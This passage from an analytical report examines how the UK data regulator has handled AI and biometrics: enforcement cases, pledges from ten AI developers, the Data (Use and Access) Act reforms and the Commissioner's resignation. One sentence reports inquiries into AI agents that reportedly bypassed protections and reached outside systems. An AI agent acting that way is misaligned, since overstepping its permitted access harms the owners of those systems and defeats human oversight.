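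Enforcement differed between the EU and Britain. European users of Facebook and Instagram were spared AI training on their data for longer, and X faced a court case in Ireland that it did not face in Britain. But ORG's larger claim, that the law requires opt-in consent for this kind of training, has not prevailed in the EU either. In *Mind the gap*, a comparison of UK and EU expectations for AI developers, the lawyer Jameson concludes that the two broadly matched by October 2026. The differences lay in practical detail, paperwork and special category data. European regulators have proposed in draft guidelines that the strict ban on processing such sensitive data may not apply in some cases when it is collected incidentally, for instance where the developer did not mean to collect it and takes steps to stop it spreading.

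### Five cases of formal action

The ICO has acted more forcefully against some other systems. ORG judged the ICO's attitude partly from its 2024 AI strategy, which the ICO wrote at ministers' request, and counted only three of the 73 paragraphs as being about regulatory action. That count gives some indication of emphasis, but the ICO's cases are better evidence, because a regulator could write three paragraphs about enforcement and still do plenty of it.

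| Organisation | System | What the ICO did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | Search engine for faces, built from photos on the web | £7.5 million fine and an order to delete UK residents' data, May 2022 | Years of litigation over whether UK law applied |
| Snap | My AI, a chatbot inside Snapchat | Preliminary enforcement notice, October 2023 | New risk assessment; case closed in May 2024 with no final order |
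| Serco Leisure | Facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record staff attendance | Enforcement notice, February 2024 | Order to stop the scans and delete the data |
| Home Office | GPS ankle tags on up to 600 migrants | Enforcement notice and formal warning, March 2024 | Order to improve its policies and privacy information; the pilot had already ended |
| Chelmer Valley High School | Facial recognition for canteen payments | Reprimand, July 2024 | No order or penalty |

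The ICO's clearest success is its action against Serco. The company and the trusts it worked with had taken biometric scans of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. The ICO found that they had not shown why they needed biometrics when cards or fobs would do, and had not given staff a clear way to refuse. It ordered them to stop rather than waiting for them to do so voluntarily.

The ICO relied on a threat to get Snap to improve its risk assessment for its chatbot, My AI. It provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to millions of UK users, including children aged 13 to 17, and warned that the company might have to withdraw My AI from the UK. Snap revised its assessment until the ICO was satisfied. The chatbot stayed available throughout, so early users were using a product whose risks, in the ICO's provisional view, Snap had not adequately assessed.

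Chelmer Valley, a school in Essex with about 1,200 pupils, had sent parents a letter asking them to reply if they did not want their child to take part. The ICO objected that silence is not consent, and that many pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. The school's case differed in law from Meta's, though the ICO's treatment of the two can look inconsistent. The school needed explicit consent because scanning a face to identify someone creates special category data, whereas Meta claimed a basis that requires only a chance to object. Much therefore depended on whether the ICO was willing to test Meta's claim.

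The Home Office case involved GPS tags, which are not AI, but it is relevant to how the government uses technology on people with little power to refuse it. The ankle tags recorded migrants' movements around the clock. The ICO found that the department had not properly assessed how intrusive this was or how it affected people who might be vulnerable. The ICO issued its notice after the pilot had ended, although officials could still consult the data.

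Three of these cases, Snap, the Home Office and Chelmer Valley, were mainly about missing or inadequate risk assessments. A regulator can establish that from an organisation's paperwork, without finding out how a model works or whether it treats people fairly. None of the five cases led to a ruling on an unfair automated decision. ORG said in its November 2024 statement that the ICO had done very little about profiling or AI in the private sector, and these cases don't refute that. ORG has also complained on social media that the ICO took no enforcement action over automated systems that expose workers to discrimination and wage theft, despite recognising the danger. The Serco order is at most a partial exception, because it concerned scanning staff, not making decisions about them.

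The Clearview case explains some of the ICO's caution. Clearview, an American company, had collected more than 20 billion images and sold searches of them to police forces and other government agencies. In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the fine and the order because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and security bodies, and the tribunal thought their work fell outside UK data protection law. The ICO appealed. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that having such customers did not exempt a private company from the law, and that Clearview's activities were related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to consider the rest of Clearview's appeal.

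The ruling makes it easier for the regulator to pursue foreign companies that scrape British people's data, but it came more than three years after the fine and left the fine undecided. That delay is a good reason for the ICO to negotiate with a company that has no British business to lose, but a less convincing one with Meta or Microsoft, which have large UK operations and did not dispute that they had to deal with the ICO.

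### The 2025 strategy and the ten developers

The ICO answered the charge of inaction most fully in its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025. It promised to scrutinise developers of foundation models (large models that companies adapt for many products), automated decisions in recruitment and public services, and police use of facial recognition. It also promised a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

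By January 2026 the ICO could cite changes by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, new guidance, and webinars that each drew more than 300 people. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) said the changes would benefit an estimated 18 million people in the UK who use AI. This figure counts AI users and does not show how many of them were treated better. The ICO named two enforcement cases, Clearview and Serco, and had begun both before the strategy existed.

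The same month, ministers asked for a plan to enable "safe AI-powered innovation". In its reply, the ICO (2026) said its work for the coming year would include the code and guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. The ICO was still preparing the code in October 2026.

The strategy's main result came on 8 October, just after the Information Commission took over. The Commission announced that ten developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handled personal data: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. Stan (2026) reported in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the regulator had picked 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of riskier training data. The eleventh was Elon Musk's xAI, for which the regulator had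 set supervision aside in favour of a formal investigation.

*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that developers must identify a lawful basis for training, be open about it, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Most of this restates duties they already had. The examples in Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* are modest. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes their data at different stages of building a model. Apple has said it will add the purposes of its training, its safety measures and its filters to its privacy documents and its legitimate interests assessment.

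These changes should help people find out what a company does with their data, even if they have never signed up to its services. The companies have promised to make the changes but were not ordered to. The Commission is monitoring whether they keep their promises, but a company that breaks one faces no penalty unless the Commission then takes action under the UK GDPR.

DIGIT's *ICO secures better data protection from AI developers* (2026) reports that the regulator also conceded that current methods of training foundation models "present technical challenges when it comes to complying with UK data protection law", and said it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. This gives weight to ORG's 2024 complaint, which argued that Meta could neither separate out sensitive data nor remove a person from a finished model, though it is not a finding that any developer broke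 the law. If an industry's standard practice is hard to reconcile with the law, one of them has to change, and the Commission has not ruled out a change to the law.

The regulator has reserved tougher measures for xAI and X. Poireault reports formal investigations into both companies' use of personal data in the chatbot Grok and the chatbot's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos. The regulator has warned that it will intervene where companies expose people to avoidable harm. It has also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems.

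The regulator has gone back to cooperating with Meta over the company's newest product. Before Meta launched its Muse AI agent in the UK in November 2026, the regulator told it that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how it uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, described in the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). The early contact and the reports due after launch are an improvement on 2024, although Meta can leave the scheme.

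### What ORG wants instead

ORG has proposed that the regulator temporarily ban high-risk uses of data while it investigates them. The regulator can already do much of this with an enforcement notice, so ORG is mainly asking it to use powers it already has. The case for a ban is strongest in AI training, because by the time the regulator rules, it may be too late to get the data out. Meta's pause in 2024 worked like a three-month ban, except that Meta could decide when it ended. A ban would harm a company that turned out to have done nothing wrong, so the regulator would need good evidence of a serious risk before using one.

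In February 2025 ORG asked Parliament to settle the dispute over consent. Its written evidence, *DUA Bill* (delli Santi, 2025), proposed amending the UK GDPR to stop companies from training commercial AI models on personal data without consent. Parliament passed the DUA Act without this change. Such a rule would be straightforward for a social network, which can ask its users, but much harder to apply to a developer that scrapes the open web and cannot contact most of the people whose data it finds.

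ORG also wants developers to disclose their training data. Apple's and Anthropic's changes concern purposes and safeguards and don't reveal what data a model was trained on. The EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. A summary would help regulators and researchers spot doubtful sources, but it would rarely show individuals whether a model had used their data.

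ORG still wants a compulsory register of public-sector AI systems, which it and other groups called for in 2023. Ministers already require central departments to publish records of many algorithmic tools, but through policy rather than statute.

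## Have the reforms left the regulator independent?

ORG blames ministers for part of the ICO's caution. The regulator has to police government departments, yet ministers choose its leaders and set the fees that fund most of its work. Since 2022 two governments have tried to redesign the regulator, and ORG has opposed much of what each proposed.

### The bill that fell in 2024

The Conservatives' DPDI Bill would have replaced the Commissioner with a board and let ministers issue a statement of strategic priorities for data protection. The regulator would have had to take the statement into account and explain how it was doing so, but it would not have had to obey it, and the duty did not extend to individual cases. But the regulator makes some of its most important choices before any case exists, when it decides which industries to examine, and the statement could have influenced those choices.

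In a 2024 briefing for the House of Lords, *The ICO Isn’t Working and How Parliament Can Fix It*, Open Rights Group asked peers to remove this power, along with ministers' power to recommend changes to the regulator's codes of practice before Parliament saw them. Other clauses in the bill would have abolished the commissioner who oversees surveillance cameras and police use of biometrics, and let the regulator turn away people who had not first complained to the organisation concerned.

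The briefing warned that the bill could cause the UK to lose its EU "adequacy" decision, the finding that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. ORG put the administrative cost to British businesses at more than £1.2 billion. The chair of the European Parliament's civil liberties committee had raised the same concern that month.

The ICO supported the bill, which Edwards said would help organisations innovate while keeping standards high. His predecessor, Elizabeth Denham, had objected in 2021 to an early plan for ministers to approve the regulator's guidance, and the government later softened its proposals. Delli Santi (2026) writes in *The ICO isn't doing its job* that the ICO was the only regulator to support the proposals fully, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the National Data Guardian and others raised concerns. This slightly overstates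 the ICO's support, because Edwards told Parliament in late 2023 that he had not seen enough evidence that one addition, a power to check benefit claimants' bank accounts, was proportionate.

### What the DUA Act kept and dropped

Labour's DUA Act became law in June 2025. It dropped the statement of priorities and kept the board.

| | Data Protection Act 2018 | DPDI Bill | DUA Act |
|---|---|---|---|
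| Who holds the powers | One Commissioner | A board | A board |
| Whom ministers choose | The Commissioner | The chair and other non-executive members | The chair and other non-executive members |
| Ministers' statement of priorities | None | Regulator must take it into account | None |
| Ministers' role in codes of practice | Regulator consults them | They can recommend changes | Regulator consults them |
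| Duties on innovation and competition | None beyond the growth duty | Must consider both | Must consider both |

Part 6 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* abolishes the office of Information Commissioner and transfers its functions to a new body, the Information Commission. The chair keeps the title of Information Commissioner. The King appoints the chair on the Secretary of State's recommendation, and the Secretary of State appoints the other non-executive members. The non-executive members choose the permanent chief executive.

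Ministers had effectively chosen the old Commissioner too. *The Information Commissioner* (2018), a schedule to the Data Protection Act, required an open competition and limited the appointee to a single term of up to seven years. But the Commissioner held all the powers alone, and ministers had no say over who else ran the organisation. Now they choose most of the board. A board makes the regulator less dependent on one person's views, which should appeal to critics of Edwards, but it also lets ministers make more appointments, and more often.

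The Act also makes it the regulator's principal objective to secure appropriate protection for personal data and promote public trust in its use. Below that objective, the regulator must consider innovation, competition, crime, public and national security, and the particular vulnerability of children. According to the government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025), these duties formalise some of the ways the ICO already worked. Delli Santi told MPs in February 2025 that the duties would push the regulator towards leniency, because they treat innovation and security as interests to weigh against data protection. ORG wanted the Act to state a plain duty to investigate breaches and apply the law diligently.

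The order of the duties favours the government's reading. A regulator that let a company break the law merely because its product was innovative would be neglecting its principal objective. The list matters more where the law lets the regulator choose, for example between an enforcement notice and a letter of advice. A cautious regulator could cite innovation as a reason for sending the letter, and a court would be reluctant to interfere.

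Some of the Act's other provisions make enforcement easier. The regulator can now compel people to attend interviews and can make an organisation pay for an expert report on its systems, which could help when nobody outside a company understands how its software works. The maximum fine for nuisance marketing rises from £500,000 to the UK GDPR level. The regulator must also publish an annual account of its investigations, how long they took and which powers it used, which should prevent some of the confusion that surrounded past enforcement figures.

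### Has the government tightened its grip?

ORG's statements about the reform seem to conflict. In November 2024 Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues welcomed the removal of "poorly thought out proposals to make the ICO beholden to ministers". In May 2026 delli Santi wrote that the reform had "further tightened the government's grip" on the regulator.

The two statements are compatible if ORG was comparing the Act with different things. Ministers have less influence under the Act than they would have had under the DPDI Bill, but more than they had under the 2018 law. ORG had already warned, when it published the November 2024 report, that Labour's new bill could weaken the ICO's independence further.

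The evidence that the reforms gave ministers a tighter grip on the regulator is limited. Delli Santi objected to a requirement to consult the Secretary of State on codes of practice, but the 2018 law already required this for the main codes and already let ministers ask for new ones. The remaining evidence is the appointments, which are a real change, and the new duties, which ministers wrote but cannot use to give the regulator instructions.

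In December 2025, after the DUA Act became law, the European Commission renewed the UK's adequacy decision until 2031. EU law makes an independent regulator one condition of such a decision. The renewal therefore counts against the claim that the Act put the regulator under government control, but it does not show that the regulator enforces the law well.

### A loan refused by software

The same Act replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Suppose a woman applies online for a £5,000 loan, and the lender's software scores her application and rejects it within seconds, without any employee looking at it.

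Under the old Article 22, the lender could do this only if the automated decision was necessary for a contract with her, if legislation authorised it, or if she had given explicit consent. Lenders usually relied on the contract and had to be ready to explain why they needed to automate the decision. She could give her side, contest the refusal and ask for a person to review it.

Under the new articles, the lender can also rely on its legitimate interests if it passes the three tests that Meta had to meet for AI training. It no longer has to show that automation was necessary. It must tell her about the decision and let her comment on it, have a human intervene and contest it. If the software used special category data, such as her medical history, restrictions close to the old ones would still apply.

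The borrower loses little, because she could already get a review and the lender could probably already automate the decision. A job applicant may lose more. An employer sifting hundreds of CVs would have struggled to prove that it needed to reject people without anyone reading them, and applicants' consent is doubtful when they might lose the job by refusing. That employer can now rely on legitimate interests instead, which is easier.

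ORG opposed the change, and delli Santi noted that members of the European Parliament had objected to the same weakening in the DPDI Bill. The old rule required organisations to justify automating a decision, while the new one relies more on individuals to challenge the result, and many will not have the time or knowledge to do so. The government argued that the old article was unclear and discouraged useful automation, and that people would keep the safeguards that matter to them, which is largely true for the loan applicant.

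Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulations what counts as meaningful human involvement, and so which decisions the rules cover. Parliament must approve these regulations but cannot amend them. Delli Santi, objecting to similar powers elsewhere in the Act, cited research showing that the Commons had not rejected a statutory instrument since 1979. Ministers could therefore narrow people's rights over automated decisions without a new Act, even if the regulator objected.

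In 2026 the ICO consulted on draft guidance about the new articles. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, thought the scope of the guidance was far too narrow. EPIC (2026) warned that "a human pressing a button" would exempt a decision from the rules even though software had made it. It also argued that the ICO underestimated the burden of contesting a decision. Someone wrongly refused public housing may have to gather evidence and wait without a home, and a rejected job applicant may win the challenge after the employer has hired somebody else.

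The rules' narrow scope comes from the Act, which the ICO cannot change. A person who approves whatever the software recommends is not meaningfully involved, so their approval should not be enough to avoid the rules. But the ICO would have to prove this was happening, perhaps from records of how long staff spend on each case and how often they overrule the software. Applicants cannot see those records, so their protection depends on whether the ICO is willing to ask for them.

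### Recruitment, growth and the memorandum

Delli Santi traces the loss of independence to 2021, when the government presented the choice of a new Commissioner as the first step in reshaping data protection. By his account, the government wrote in the vacancy notice that it expected the successful candidate to "support the government deregulatory agenda". About 30 MPs and peers from several parties accused the government of seeking a Commissioner "whose policy views match its own" and asked ministers to restart the recruitment without policy criteria.

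The notice is good evidence of what ministers wanted, but it is harder to say whether they got it. ICO's *New UK Information Commissioner begins term* (2022) records that Edwards had been New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner for almost eight years and a lawyer for more than 14, so he was plainly qualified. He later supported both governments' bills. ORG conceded in its own briefing that "correlation does not prove causation", and a Commissioner may back a reform because he agrees with it. Delli Santi also weakens the account by implying that Denham left two years early. The legal maximum was seven years, but she was appointed for five and stayed slightly longer.

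In emails released under freedom of information law, Edwards expressed disappointment that the DPDI Bill had fallen and said the ICO would look at which proposals it could pursue "where legislative changes were not strictly required". In his evidence to MPs, delli Santi described this as carrying out the bill regardless of Parliament's will. A regulator may change its own procedures without new legislation, so the review itself was not improper. But it suggests that Edwards shared the bill's aims and was not merely being polite to ministers.

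The growth duty lets ministers apply pressure more openly. At the end of 2024 the government asked regulators for ideas to promote growth. The ICO replied in January 2025 with pledges including clearer rules on AI, data protection training for small firms and a scheme for testing new products under temporarily relaxed rules. Delli Santi complained that the ICO had also presented its tolerance of AI training on British users' data as a contribution to growth.

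Government guidance gives ORG some support, since it says the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives". Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues wanted the ICO to explain how it would protect law-abiding firms from competitors that cut corners, and to consult the competition regulator when doing so. The ICO still fined companies after the pledges, including Capita and Reddit, but those cases did not require it to obstruct a technology that ministers were promoting. When AI training did require that, the ICO negotiated.

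ORG also objects to the ICO's January 2026 memorandum with the government. Delli Santi quotes ministers as describing a "relationship of partnership rather than opposition", and argues that this brings the regulator too close to the departments it polices. The memorandum is useful, since it mostly commits the government to improve its own data protection. But it came soon after the ICO declined to take formal action over the larger Afghan leak, so the partnership was bound to look like an alternative to enforcement. The ICO could best answer this criticism with a tough decision against a ministry that broke its promises.

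Delli Santi also accuses the ICO of advising ministers on how to weaken the Freedom of Information Act. Giving advice is a normal part of a regulator's work and can improve a bad proposal. It becomes a problem if the regulator helps design restrictions in private and then has to judge disputes about them.

Ministers answer concerns about independence by pointing to the regulator's legal position. *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026), an announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), promises "strong, independent oversight" and states that the change does not alter the regulator's role or powers. That answers a charge of legal control, but ORG mostly complains that the regulator anticipates what ministers want, which legal powers do little to prevent.

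### A year without a Commissioner

Edwards stepped back from his duties on 26 February 2026 while an independent investigator looked into complaints about his conduct at work. ORG launched its "Reset the ICO" campaign in May, before the outcome was known, arguing that a new leader alone would not fix the regulator. The campaign's petition, *Reset the ICO*, has a target of only 500 signatures, but one signatory is himself a regulator. Scotland's Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, announced that he had signed it in *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*.

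Edwards resigned on 19 June. According to the ICO (2026), the investigation had found a case to answer and concluded that his behaviour fell short of what the public could expect from an official. Liz Kendall, then the minister responsible, said she had seen evidence of "vulgar and highly sexualized language" in his dealings with staff (Muncaster, 2026, *Information Commissioner Resigns After Workplace Investigation*). Edwards accepted that he had shown poor judgement and made inappropriate attempts at humour, but disagreed with how the investigation had been run (Markson, 2026, *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'*).

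None of this concerned enforcement policy, so the resignation is not evidence for or against ORG's criticism of the ICO's record. In ORG's *John Edwards resignation is opportunity to appoint a regulator with teeth*, Jim Killock asked Parliament to ensure that the new Commission's leaders wanted to enforce the law, "including against government data failures".

The resignation also disrupted the planned handover. A minister explained in a Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations* (2026), that Edwards had already become the Commission's first chair in August 2025, when it existed in law but had no functions. In July 2026 the government appointed seven non-executive members and advertised for a new chair, with applications closing on 19 August, according to the ICO's *Seven Non-Executive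 Members appointed to Information Commission Board* (2026).

The Commission took over on 30 September with Paul Arnold, previously Edwards's deputy, as interim chief executive. His appointment can last up to two years, Local Government Lawyer reported. As of early December the government had not announced a permanent chair, and the UK has had no working Information Commissioner for more than nine months. The vacancy also affects independence, because it leaves the board without the member best protected from the government. Ministers can dismiss other non-executive members on specified grounds, but removing the chair takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

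On 26 November ministers launched a review of the Commission's culture, accountability and governance, led by Karon Monaghan KC, an equality and human rights barrister. DCMS's *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (2026) says she will examine how the Commission handles staff concerns and deals with DCMS, the department that now oversees it. She is due to report in the first quarter of 2027, and the government has promised to publish her findings. The review could reveal more about ministers' influence over the Commission, although ministers commissioned it. DCMS did not list enforcement policy among the subjects she will examine.

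### ORG's proposals for oversight

ORG's main remedy is to give a parliamentary select committee responsibility for the regulator's budget and for appointing its leaders. Delli Santi told Parliament that committees of MPs had recommended something similar in 2003, 2006 and 2014. At present a committee can question the government's preferred candidate, but ministers can ignore its opinion. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues suggested a more modest step, giving the committee a veto over the appointment. The Treasury Committee already has such a veto over who leads the Office for Budget Responsibility, the official economic forecaster.

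With a veto, ministers would have to defend their choice of Commissioner to MPs who could reject it. That would have been useful in 2021, when ministers were open about wanting a Commissioner who shared their aims. A veto would not guarantee a tougher regulator, because the governing party usually has a majority on select committees and MPs may care as much as ministers about attracting technology companies.

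ORG also wants people to be able to appeal when the regulator mishandles their complaints. A company that receives a fine or an enforcement notice can ask a tribunal to reconsider the decision on its merits, as Experian and Clearview did. Someone whose complaint the regulator dismisses can use the tribunal only to challenge procedural failures, and otherwise needs a judicial review, which is expensive and, after *Delo*, hard to win. While the DUA Act was going through Parliament, the government argued that the tribunal was not suited to judging the substance of complaints. Delli Santi replied that the tribunal already applies the same law when companies appeal. That is a good answer to doubts about its expertise, but it doesn't address whether the tribunal has the capacity to hear these complaints.

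ORG has not settled on who should hear these appeals. It proposed the tribunal in its briefings to Parliament in 2024 and 2025, but in its November 2024 report it said the tribunal lacked the capacity and called for a new Data Rights Ombudsman. The potential caseload is a reason to prefer the ombudsman, since there would have been about 1,500 cases if only 2% of the people who complained to the ICO in 2025-26 had appealed. An ombudsman could handle them more cheaply than a court and spot patterns in the regulator's mistakes, but would need money and the power to make the regulator reconsider its decisions.

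The group would also make the Commission's members wait two years after leaving before working for industries they had regulated. Open Rights Group points out that Denham joined a law firm days after her term ended, and that the firm had advised Facebook. It offers no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced her decisions, and the ICO's investigation of Facebook was among its toughest. A waiting period would still spare future Commissioners that suspicion.

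Letting public interest groups complain without a named victim would offer more to people affected by AI than any of the other proposals. The UK GDPR leaves room for such a rule, but Parliament has not adopted it, so ORG had to complain about Meta on behalf of five of its own staff. Affected people were easy to find because millions use Meta's service, but they are much harder to find when a tool screens tenants or job applicants, because the people it rejects may not know it exists. Under the proposed rule, a group with evidence of a fault could go to the regulator without first finding someone the tool had rejected.
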